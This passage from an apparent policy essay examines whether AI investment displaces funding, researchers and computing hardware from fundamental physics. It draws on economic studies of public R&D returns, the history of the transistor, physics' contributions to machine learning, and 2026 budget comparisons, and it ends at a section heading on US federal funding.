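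A more practical defence is that theorists lack data. In the early 1920s, physicists had many puzzling measurements of the light given off by atoms, and they could check a new theory against them within weeks. Today the Standard Model agrees with nearly every measurement made at particle accelerators, so experiments offer few clues about what lies beyond it. Effects of quantum gravity might appear clearly only at energies around a million billion times higher than the LHC can reach. Even a correct idea can take a long time to test. Gravitational waves were detected 99 years after they were predicted, and the Higgs boson 48 years after.

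New data have also become much more expensive. Ernest Rutherford and two colleagues found the atomic nucleus with equipment that fitted on a table. The two teams that discovered the Higgs boson published a joint measurement of its mass in 2015, in a paper with 5,154 authors. Fundamental physics is therefore one of the clearest examples of premise 3, whichever side is right about theory.

Whether more money would help depends on the reason for the slowdown. If physicists lack data, cancelling a detector such as the LHCb upgrade will prolong the problem. Hossenfelder instead argues that theorists' poor judgement has affected which experiments get built, and she has opposed spending billions on a larger collider mainly in the hope of finding new particles. Her argument is weaker against experiments that investigate a known puzzle with more precise measurements, such as LHCb's study of matter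 and antimatter or experiments on neutrino mass.

AI cannot have caused this slowdown. Smolin and Hossenfelder both published their criticisms before the AI spending boom, and the original *Nature* study covers papers only up to 2010. AI investment could still make things worse by taking money or people from physics, but these critics describe a slowdown that began before physics faced that competition.

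### Do AI breakthroughs exhaust themselves?

AI research appears to be an exception to the general decline. One study in the inventory by Wu and colleagues found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, although another found that AI patents became less so. In October 2026, Lu, Bao and colleagues argued in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this success may not last. They studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, a period that included three major advances: AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012; the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's chatbots; and large language models.

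One study measured how widely researchers spread their attention using the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract. It calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and rose to 0.33 over the next eight years, while AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%.

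Researchers also moved between subjects, with 54% of 918,862 switches between AI, computer systems and theory being into AI. The net movement into AI could be much smaller than this suggests, because the other 46% include everyone who left the field. Peer reviewers' confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, possibly because many were judging work outside their expertise.

The claim about exhaustion depends on counting ideas, which Lu and her co-authors identify with nouns. A noun becomes an active idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it stops being active after three years without meeting that threshold. After AlexNet and again after the Transformer, new ideas appeared faster for a while and then more slowly. The number of active ideas rose towards a ceiling and later fell, modestly after AlexNet and more sharply after the Transformer.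 Lu and her co-authors found a similar pattern in structural biology after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, and after an important advance in microscopy. They say too few years have passed since 2022 for a firm conclusion about language models.

This evidence is thin even for the earlier advances. Each period's idea counts are fitted with a separate six-parameter curve, but the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six yearly counts, and a curve that flexible can match almost any six numbers. Counting nouns is also a poor way to count ideas, since researchers who call many different designs "transformers" will appear to have fewer ideas than they do. A narrower vocabulary doesn't show that AI systems have stopped improving.

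The finding that attention has narrowed is more reliable, because it does not depend on those curves. The narrowing might matter because, as Weitzman's model suggests, a field in which everyone works on the same approach may have fewer promising combinations left when that approach runs out. Deep learning came from a line of research that most of the field had once abandoned. The next advance in AI may also come from work that few people are doing now, and Lu and her co-authors want conferences and funders to protect such work. Their argument would apply to physics too if physicists left for AI in large numbers, but their data on researchers changing subjects cover only computer science.

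## How discoveries in physics reach the economy

Premise 2 is that the ideas behind growth depend, in the long run, on discoveries in basic science, including physics. Its defenders often point to the transistor, the electronic switch inside every computer chip. The transistor's history is a good test because it runs from a discovery about atoms to the processors that train AI models.

### From quantum mechanics to AI chips

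Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger found the equations of quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, while trying to explain the light that atoms give off. They had no practical use in mind, and their work was the fundamental physics of its day.

In 1928, Felix Bloch applied the new equations of quantum mechanics to electrons in a crystal. Alan Wilson used this work in 1931 to explain why some solids conduct electricity and others don't. Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands, and they carry a current only if there are empty levels close in energy to move into. A metal's highest occupied band has such levels. In an insulator that band is full, and the gap to the next one is too large for electrons to cross. A semiconductor such as silicon has a smaller gap, and impurities can supply electrons that carry current. Replacing one silicon atom in a million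 with phosphorus, which has one more outer electron, makes silicon conduct about a million times better.

Engineers had used semiconductors for decades without this theory. Ferdinand Braun found in 1874 that some crystals let current through more easily in one direction, and early radios used such crystals to detect signals. In 1922 Oleg Losev, a Russian radio technician, amplified signals with a zinc oxide crystal. He couldn't explain the effect, and nobody built an industry on it. In 1925 Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a device much like a modern transistor, but he apparently never made one that worked.

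During the Second World War, American laboratories learned to make much purer silicon and germanium to produce better crystal detectors for radar. In 1945 William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, tried and failed to control the current in a semiconductor with an electric field. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior. While investigating this, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor in December 1947. Quantum theory had helped them understand why Shockley's design failed, and wartime radar research had produced germanium pure enough to work with.

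Engineers did most of the work after that. In the early 1950s, Bell Labs researchers grew large single crystals and reduced impurities to about one atom in ten billion. In 1958, Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit, with several components on one piece of germanium. Robert Noyce designed a version in 1959 that was easier to manufacture. Around the same time, Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng covered silicon with its own oxide, which largely solved the problem of trapped electrons. They also built the kind of transistor Shockley had wanted, which nearly all chips now use.

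Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion. Much of this improvement came from the research that Bloom and his colleagues counted at chip companies and equipment makers, but it also relied on older physics. By the mid-2000s, the oxide layer in transistors was only about five atoms thick, and electrons were leaking through it by a quantum effect that physicists had worked out in the 1920s. Engineers could therefore calculate the leak, and they switched to a thicker layer of a different material.

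Quantum mechanics preceded the transistor by about 21 years and the microprocessor by 45. Losev's amplifier suggests that someone might have stumbled on a transistor without quantum mechanics, but it is much harder to imagine anyone fitting billions of them onto a chip by trial and error. Only the first step was fundamental physics, however. Everything after 1928 was either engineering or research on solids, and private companies did much of it.

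### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr's account of economic history explains why Losev's discovery led nowhere. He divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, the instructions for making it work. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular summary of his work, inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that something worked but not why, so they had little to guide further improvements. Some wasted years trying to build perpetual motion machines or turn metals into gold. Britain and Sweden acquired windmills and the printing press, yet income per person barely grew between the fourteenth century and the early eighteenth.

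The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave Mokyr half of that year's economics Nobel. Aghion and Howitt shared the other half for their 1992 model of growth.

Technology sometimes comes before the science that explains it, and the steam engine is the usual example. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work heat can do, and physicists did not settle the laws of thermodynamics until around 1850. Carnot was trying to understand existing engines, so in this case technology led to fundamental physics.

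Newcomen's engine did rely on an earlier discovery, though. Steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) traced the engine back to Evangelista Torricelli, who discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and to Otto von Guericke, who built the first vacuum pump. The science of heat came after Newcomen's engine, but it proved useful too. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his own engine in the 1890s.

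Critics of Mokyr can point to cotton spinning, the most important industry of the early Industrial Revolution, whose inventors needed skill with wood and metal but almost no science. The economic historian Robert Allen attributes much of the mechanization to Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth buying. Mokyr also gives a large role to skilled craftsmen who could turn a design into a working machine, and to a society that did not let groups threatened by change block it.

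His theory supports a weaker version of premise 2, in which invention can run ahead of science for a long time but not indefinitely. The science that sustains invention has to concern the technology in question, and the theory doesn't imply that every branch of physics is equally useful.

### Evidence from citations

Histories of individual discoveries are a biased sample, because people rarely write about discoveries that led nowhere. In *The Dual Frontier* (*Science*, 2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones looked for a general pattern by linking 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers through their citations. They counted the citation steps between each patent and the nearest paper, and between each paper and the nearest patent. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away. A paper that no patent cites is two steps away if a one-step paper cites it.

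Of papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. Most of the linked papers and patents were two to four citation steps from the other group. Papers in nanotechnology and computer hardware were among the nearest to patents, at roughly two steps, and mathematics papers were the farthest, at about five. Molecular biology patents were close to science, while many patents for things like chairs and ladders had no link to it.

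These figures show that science and invention are closely connected, but a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. Long citation chains are especially weak evidence. If every paper cites 30 others, three steps back can reach as many as 27,000 papers, and it would be surprising if none were by a physicist. A field five steps from any patent may be the foundation for all the work closer to patents, as some mathematics surely is, or other scientists may cite it without depending on it.

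### What public research returns

Other economists have tried to measure the effect on productivity directly. This is difficult because governments may spend more on research when the economy is already doing well, and because the benefits arrive many years later. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the history behind every major postwar change in the research budgets of five American agencies, including NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. They kept only the changes that did not seem to respond to economic conditions, then tracked productivity for 15 years after each.

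Outside defence, funding increases that raised the government's stock of research capital by 1% raised TFP by about 0.2%, though the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of the gain came from states also building more schools, universities and roads. After removing that contribution, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that a 1% larger stock raises TFP by 0.11%. The stock is worth about 6% of GDP, so an extra dollar of research capital would add roughly $1.80 to output each year (0.11 ÷ 0.06), a return of 180% before allowing for the research going out of date. Their different methods gave returns between 140% and 210%.

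They calculate that this research supplied about a fifth of American productivity growth since the Second World War. Its contribution fell from 0.48 percentage points a year in 1947–69 to 0.19 in 2010–21. Their estimates for defence research were too imprecise to show whether it had any benefit.

The result depends heavily on the space race. After a typical funding increase, most of the additional money went to NASA, followed by NIH. Without NASA, the central estimate hardly changes but becomes much less certain, and in the version that also estimates defence research separately, it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Excluding the late 1950s and early 1960s also weakens the result. Much of NASA's budget in those years paid for rockets and spacecraft, so the result is better evidence for public research in general than for discoveries about nature.

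Arnaud Dyèvre (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, using data on listed American companies from 1950 to 2020. He compared how much they benefited from publicly and privately funded research in related technologies. To test whether the research caused the benefits, he relied on the patent office assigning applications to examiners more or less at random. Some examiners approve far more than others, so some companies happened to be surrounded by more patented technology.

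He found that publicly funded research raised other companies' productivity two to three times as much as private research did. One probable reason is that patents from public research were more than twice as likely to draw on scientific papers. He estimates that the decline in public research explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950, a little more than the fifth to a quarter that Fieldhouse and Mertens found. But listed companies are unusually large and account for only about a quarter of American jobs.

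*The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared patents by who paid for them and who owned them. Government-funded patents owned by private organizations made up 2% of the total but accounted for about 20% of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and GDP. A later version, *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From?* (2026), estimated the social return to public research at about twice the return to private research. Patents funded by NIH and the National Science Foundation had the strongest links to growth, followed by those funded by the Department of Energy and NASA. But patents are a poor measure of the benefits of fundamental physics, since physicists publish most of their findings rather than patent them. The comparison by research field covered only healthcare, electronics, chemicals and engineering.

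### Why companies do too little basic research

In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) used data on French companies from 2000 to 2006 to estimate how much spillovers lead companies to underinvest in basic research. They reasoned that a company active in many industries has more chances to use an unexpected result. For example, the chemical company DuPont let Wallace Carothers study large molecules without a product in mind, and the work led to nylon. The French companies active in more industries did devote a larger share of their research to basic questions.

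Akcigit and his co-authors used this pattern and patent citations to build a model of the whole economy. It implies that companies ignore 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. The resulting misuse of research effort lowers people's welfare as much as a 4.6% cut in their consumption would. Total research spending was close to the best level, but companies did too little basic research and too much applied research, because each was trying to take customers from its rivals. Subsidizing all research at the same rate therefore does little good. In the model, the best policy pays 49% of the cost of companies' basic research and 11% of the cost of their applied research.

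The model is also relevant to premise 3. In it, public research makes private research more productive, and the decline in public funding over three decades accounts for roughly half of the fall in American research productivity. Bloom and his co-authors had suggested such a link without testing it. The result comes from a simulation with parameters from French companies, and it doesn't show that restoring the funding would reverse the fall in productivity.

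None of these studies can show what one field is worth. An average return of 180% could include some fields that return far more and others that return nothing. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of single programmes have the opposite problem, because those programmes may not represent public research as a whole. The effect of a small field is also too small to isolate in national data. Suppose a country spends 0.005% of GDP a year on a field whose research loses 16% of its value each year. The stock of research would level off at about 0.03% of GDP. Even if that stock earned the 180% return, it would raise output by less than 0.06%, and measured TFP often moves by ten times that much from one year to the next.

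### The sceptic's case about new particles

Some discoveries in fundamental physics have had important practical uses. Nuclear physics led to reactors, which supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and to the radioactive tracers that hospitals use in tens of millions of scans a year. Relativity is used in satellite navigation to correct the clocks on GPS satellites, which run about 38 millionths of a second a day faster than clocks on the ground. Without the correction, the error in distance would grow by about 11 kilometres a day. When engineers launched a test satellite in 1977, they first left the correction switched off, and the clock drifted almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted. Without the theory, they would still have noticed the drift and could have corrected it, though they would not have known its cause.

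Sceptics argue that we can infer little from this record about the discoveries physicists hope to make at colliders today. Electrons in a silicon chip have to cross an energy gap of about one electronvolt, the unit physicists use for particle energies. Quantum mechanics was useful because it described matter at those everyday energies. The Large Hadron Collider collides protons at 13.6 trillion electronvolts, and the particles it was built to find decay almost at once. A Higgs boson lasts less than a billionth of a trillionth of a second. Philip Anderson, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on solids, argued in 1972 that the more particle physicists learned about fundamental laws, the less relevant those laws became to the rest of science. He later opposed the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993.

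Physicists reply that experts have often been wrong about what would be useful. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", but the first reactor ran nine years later. Carl Anderson found the positron, the electron's antimatter twin, in 1932. About forty years later, doctors began using positrons in PET scanners, which help them locate tumours.

These examples all involve particles that are cheap to obtain. Positrons come from radioactive atoms that a hospital can make in a small accelerator, and neutrons come from ordinary nuclei. Particles that need large machines have been less useful. Physicists discovered the pion in 1947, and doctors later treated cancer patients with pion beams, but the beams did no better than ordinary radiation in clinical trials, and the treatment centres stopped using them in the 1990s. Nobody has found a practical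 use for the W boson, the top quark or the Higgs.

A long delay also reduces the value of a discovery today. At an interest rate of 3%, a benefit of $1 billion arriving in 50 years is worth about $230 million now, and one arriving in 100 years about $50 million. Other kinds of basic research may have unforeseen uses too, which is a reason to fund a range of basic science but not to favour particle physics over the study of materials. The sceptics have the better argument about direct uses of new particles, although they cannot rule out a surprise.

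### Instruments, methods and people

The stronger economic case for physics rests on the tools physicists build and the people they train. Many hospitals treat cancer with linear accelerators, which were developed partly from machines for studying nuclei and partly from wartime radar. Particle accelerators also gave scientists a powerful source of X-rays, because electrons circling in a ring lose energy as X-rays. Particle physicists considered this loss a nuisance, but other researchers asked to use the X-rays, and biologists now use rings built for the purpose to work out the structures of proteins. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of such structures, most of which came from X-ray studies.

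The best-known by-product of physics research is the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it at CERN in 1989 to help physicists around the world share information, and in 1993 CERN released the software for anyone to use free of charge. Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, lost ground after the university announced that it would charge some users. Something like the web would probably have appeared anyway, but it might have been less open. Developers now train language models largely on text from the web.

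Massimo Florio, an economist at the University of Milan, and two co-authors tried to put such benefits into money. Their 2016 study compared the LHC's costs from 1993 to 2025, about €13.5 billion, with the following benefits:

| Benefit | € billion | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | 5.5 | Higher pay over their careers |
| Gains to suppliers and users of CERN software | 5.3 | Extra profits and avoided costs |
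| Value to people who never use it | 3.2 | Survey of what people would pay for the research |
| Visits, media and other cultural benefits | 2.1 | Travel costs and time spent |
| Scientific publications | 0.3 | Cost of producing papers and value of citations |

The benefits total €16.4 billion, about €2.9 billion more than the costs. After varying their assumptions at random many thousands of times, Florio and his co-authors estimated a chance of about 90% that benefits exceed costs. They assigned no value to future uses of the discoveries themselves, because nobody can forecast those uses.

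The gain depends on the €3.2 billion that, according to the survey, people would pay for research they never use. Without it, costs slightly exceed benefits. The training and supplier benefits, which are most likely to raise output, come to €10.8 billion, less than the machine cost. The students might have earned as much after a doctorate in another branch of physics, and the suppliers might have learned as much from building fusion reactors or telescopes. The study reasonably defends the LHC as something the public values, but it gives only weak support to the claim that growth depends on the LHC.

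For premise 4, this means that losing trained people and skilled suppliers could affect the economy sooner than losing a particular discovery would. It also means that a government could preserve much of the economic benefit by spending the same money on other demanding scientific projects.

### What machine learning owes to physics

In the essay *UK Physics Cuts*, technology consultant Harper argues that AI is "downstream of physics" and that cutting physics to pay for AI therefore weakens both. His main evidence is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made modern machine learning possible.

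In 1982 Hopfield described a network of simple units, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1). He borrowed its mathematics from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms influence each other's direction. Each state of the network has an energy

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$. The network stores a pattern by strengthening the links between units that agree in it, which gives the pattern a low energy. When someone enters a damaged version, the units switch one at a time whenever that lowers the energy, and the network usually settles into the complete pattern.

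Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski then added randomness. In their Boltzmann machine, named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a state with energy $E$ occurs with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. The network explores many states at high temperatures and settles into low-energy ones as the temperature falls. Language models use a formula of the same form to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities, and developers still call the setting that controls randomness the temperature. But statisticians and economists had already derived that formula in other ways.

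Today's language models are neither Hopfield networks nor Boltzmann machines. Developers train them with backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and draws more on calculus than on physics. Stacks of simplified Boltzmann machines helped Hinton revive interest in deep networks in 2006, but researchers later found that they could train such networks without them. Other fields also contributed to AI. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, the economist Scott Wallsten traces reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to B. F. Skinner's experiments on training animals. He also credits Paul Werbos, whose early work on backpropagation grew out of research on economic forecasting and other complex systems.

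Harper is therefore right that AI owes a good deal to physics, for both its chips and some of its methods. Most of that contribution came from the physics of solids, magnets and heat, and little came from particle physics or cosmology. Hopfield had worked on semiconductors before he turned to biology and then to networks, while Hinton had studied psychology. Physics helped machine learning partly because a physicist was free to take his methods into another subject, so a physicist who leaves for AI today may be a loss to physics but still bring something useful to AI.

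## What would count as AI displacing physics

AI displaces physics when it draws away money, people or equipment that physics would otherwise have had. Identifying displacement requires comparing what physics has now with the counterfactual, meaning what it would have had if AI had not grown.

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) requires departments proposing significant spending to compare every option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the proposal does not go ahead. Business as usual can differ from last year's budget. If a government had already planned to cut physics funding by 5%, a 5% cut in the year it launches an AI programme does not count as displacement by AI.

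### Six ways to lose £10 million

Imagine a country that spends £1 billion a year on science, including £200 million on AI and £100 million on physics research. A year later, physics research gets £90 million. The same fall could happen for very different reasons:

| What happened | AI budget afterwards | Physics research without the favour to AI | Loss due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister takes 10% from every other field to expand AI | £280 million | £100 million | £10 million |
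| Every field loses 10%, including AI | £180 million | £90 million | None |
| Total science spending falls by £80 million, but the minister spares AI | £200 million | £92 million | £2 million |
| Electricity and overseas subscriptions cost physicists £10 million more | £200 million | £90 million | None |
| £10 million of physics grants move to an "AI for science" programme, and the same people continue the same work | £210 million | £100 million | None, except on paper |
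| A tenth of research groups close because their leaders retire, and the agency takes back the money | £200 million | £90 million | None |

In the third case, an equal cut would have taken 8% from every field, so physics would have lost £8 million anyway. Sparing AI shifted its share of the cut onto the other fields, which accounts for the remaining £2 million of the £10 million that physics lost.

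The fourth case would change if data centres had raised the price of electricity, because part of the extra cost would be due to AI. The fifth depends on what the new programme requires. A physicist who must spend a third of the grant developing machine-learning methods may have lost a third of the original research, even if the grant is no smaller.

Researchers have a financial reason to relabel their work as AI. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) examined 58,746 NIH-funded medical research projects and found that those involving AI received $675,129 on average, 13.4% more than the rest. The AI projects may simply have been larger, and the figures cover only medicine, but a physicist who saw a similar gap would be tempted to mention AI in the next application.

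Physics funding also fell before AI could have been the cause. The postwar boom in American physics funding ended abruptly in the late 1960s, according to Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026). More recently, *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) found that many of the subjects losing money from Canada's science and engineering funder were in the pure sciences and mathematics. This pattern is compatible with displacement, but also with most of the other cases in the table.

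### How AI could take money, people and machines

The simplest way AI could displace physics is through a public budget with a fixed total, where money for a new priority has to come from something else. Physics loses only if the money would otherwise have gone to physics. If a finance minister increases the science budget to pay for AI, the money may come from hospitals or taxpayers instead. AI funding can therefore rise in the same year that physics funding falls without causing the fall.

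Cuts also fall unevenly within physics. The CERN Council sets each member state's contribution, which is 186 million Swiss francs for Britain in 2026, and a government cannot reduce its own share to save money. If £60 million of the imaginary £100 million went on commitments like this, an overall cut of 10% would take £10 million from the remaining £40 million, and university groups and new experiments would lose a quarter of their funding.

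AI can also draw people away without any change in the physics budget. Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes to pay. Training a scientist takes years, so the number of scientists hardly changes when funders suddenly spend more. If it didn't change at all, a 10% increase in spending would raise pay by 10% and produce no additional research. If each 1% rise in pay attracted 1% more scientists, the same increase would raise both pay and the number of scientists by just under 5%.

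*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) describes a study by Austan Goolsbee, then an economist at the University of Chicago, that compared federal research spending with scientists' wages from 1968 to 1994, when much of the money went to defence. Pay rose for physicists and for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed. It did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also raised costs for companies without government money, so they could afford less research.

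Goolsbee studied public spending that crowded out private research. The worry about physics is the reverse, that private spending on AI crowds out publicly funded research. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million to pay 100 physicists $100,000 each. If AI companies push up the pay of people with similar skills by 25%, the laboratory can afford only 80 physicists on the same budget. The 20 fewer physicists are a loss to physics in the sense defined above.

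The strength of this effect today is uncertain. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American companies, found that when established firms spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared in their industry, especially where researchers were hard to find. That fits Goolsbee's argument, but the firms may also have been defending themselves in other ways. SSTI's *Is public R&D spending complementary and thus “additional” to private R&D spending* describes a survey of 35 years of studies with conflicting findings on whether public research spending adds to private spending or replaces it.

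High salaries at AI companies do not prove that physicists are leaving. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years, but the offer went to an AI researcher, and the essay is about universities losing people who already worked on AI. It also cites evidence that scientists accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish, so physics laboratories can probably keep some people for less than the market rate. Over a longer period, higher pay in AI may persuade more students to train in mathematics and computing.

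The remaining way AI could displace physics is through equipment. Physicists and AI companies buy many of the same processors. But physicists' simulations of particles or galaxies often need double precision (about 16 significant digits) because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Most AI calculations need far fewer digits, so a manufacturer whose main customers are AI companies has good reason to design for low precision. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* reports that the price of Nvidia's processors has risen faster than their double-precision performance.

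Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers* compares recent chips by how many trillion double-precision calculations they can do each second. Nvidia's Hopper can do 34, its successor Blackwell 40, and the newer Rubin 33. Rubin can reach 200 on matrix calculations by combining lower-precision ones, but not every simulation can use this method.

Physicists do not depend entirely on Nvidia, however. AMD (2026) has developed a processor for scientific computing, the MI430X, which it projects will reach 200 trillion double-precision calculations per second without such a workaround. NVIDIA (2026) has kept some double-precision hardware in Rubin and lists three public research centres in Germany and the United States whose next supercomputers will use Rubin. AI sales also pay for improvements in memory and networking that scientists can use. Showing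 displacement would require evidence that physicists could have bought more useful computing power for the same money without the AI boom.

### When private investment matters

Companies' investment in AI comes from shareholders and lenders, so it need not take money from publicly funded physics. This private investment can also be a reason to spend less public money on AI. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute argued in 2025 that government support should fill gaps that companies leave and not come at the expense of other sciences.

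Private investment can still affect physics indirectly, for example by raising scientists' pay or the price of equipment. Memory chips have become more expensive, and Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to the increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). A physics laboratory buying memory for a new computer also has to pay the higher price.

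AI could also displace physics through borrowing, though this is a more remote possibility. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money. If it also made government borrowing more expensive, interest payments would take up more of the public budget. But that would reduce the money available for schools and roads as well as physics, so physics's share of the loss would be small.

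Politicians may matter more than interest rates. When companies spend hundreds of billions on a technology, a government may fear falling behind and shift its own research money toward that technology. Private investment then leads to displacement, but only because the government chose to respond that way.

### The size of the two sides

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend up to $828 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Fitzgerald calculates that the first four had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. ComSoc Techblog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share of spending at about 75% for a similar group that included Oracle instead of SpaceX. Applying that share to the $828 billion gives up to roughly $620 billion for AI.

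The U.S. Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $1.24 billion for high-energy physics and $0.87 billion for nuclear physics in 2026. The White House (2026) budget tables do not list fundamental physics separately for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university physics. They show an estimated $1.32 billion for all NSF mathematics and physical sciences, including chemistry and astronomy, so physics gets less than that. Countries are contributing about 1.28 billion Swiss francs to CERN, or about $1.6 billion at $1.25 per franc.

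| Yearly spending, 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Five technology companies, all capital spending | Up to 828 |
| The part that is for AI, if 75% | About 620 |
| US Department of Energy, high-energy and nuclear physics | 2.1 |
| NSF, all mathematics and physical sciences | 1.3 |
| Contributions to CERN | About 1.6 |

The AI spending is over 120 times the three public budgets, which total about $5 billion. That total leaves out NASA's space telescopes and the national programmes of Europe, Japan and China, but even if those cost another $10 billion, the ratio would still be about 40. On average, the five companies spend more in a day than the Department of Energy spends on high-energy and nuclear physics in a year. CERN's proposed next collider, in a 91-kilometre tunnel, would cost around 15 billion Swiss francs, or about eight days of the companies' spending.

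Sums that are small for the AI industry would transform physics. A quarter of 1% of the companies' spending would double the Department of Energy's budget for the two fields. These comparisons are weak evidence of displacement, though, because nobody was choosing whether to fund a data centre or a collider.

The ratio can also rise without physics losing anything. Spending by the four largest technology companies was on course to rise by 77% between 2025 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Over the same period, the Department of Energy's approved budget for high-energy and nuclear physics rose from $2.05 billion to $2.10 billion, or about 2.5% before inflation. The ratio is more informative about shared markets, because a customer that spends a hundred times as much as physicists do will have far more influence over what chip makers design.

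### How AI could add to physics

AI could also leave physics better off. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), a proposal from within the field, describes how AI could speed up discovery at existing and planned facilities. If AI sorts a detector's data better and so produces more useful measurements, physicists may learn more from the same budget. A government that wants to show what AI can do for science may also pay for experiments it would otherwise have rejected.

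Duffy and Elbaum (2025), in *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, add that AI depends on other sciences for problems to work on. They compare funding AI while cutting those sciences to buying a world-class supercomputer and having nothing worthwhile to run on it. This is a reason for governments to fund both, though they do not always do so. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, make a similar point about basic and applied research, which can make each other more productive but may still compete for the same federal money.

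Additional money may also be temporary. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 and then held it roughly level. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the sudden growth and slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers and did little to improve young scientists' careers. An AI programme that pays for physics for five years could likewise train people whom nobody can afford to employ when the funding ends.

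### Four questions for each case

Nobody can observe what would have happened to physics without AI investment, so the evidence for displacement has to come from answering several questions together. The same questions apply to people and equipment, measured in number of researchers or hours of computing time.

1. **Did total research funding fall?** If it did, physics would probably have lost something anyway. The answer should be based on money spent, because budgets can mislead. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* found that the NSF was awarding fewer grants than its long-run average even though Congress had kept its funding nearly flat.
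2. **Did AI funding rise?** An increase matters most when it comes out of the same budget as physics. If AI funding stayed level while everything else fell, AI may still account for part of the loss, as in the case where the minister spared it.
3. **Did one decision cause both?** A document that moves money from one to the other is the best evidence. President Trump's 2027 budget request moved $1.2 billion from the Department of Energy's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum technology, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. But the House's spending bill gave the new office nothing, so this was only proposed displacement. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports a White House plan to take money for AI in science from several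 agencies while total research funding falls, but not which fields would lose.
4. **Did the work stop or change its name?** If the same physicists are still running the same experiment on an AI grant, physics has lost little. If they had to drop the experiment to qualify for the grant, the loss is real even when the amount of money is the same.

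## United States: federal money for physics and for AI

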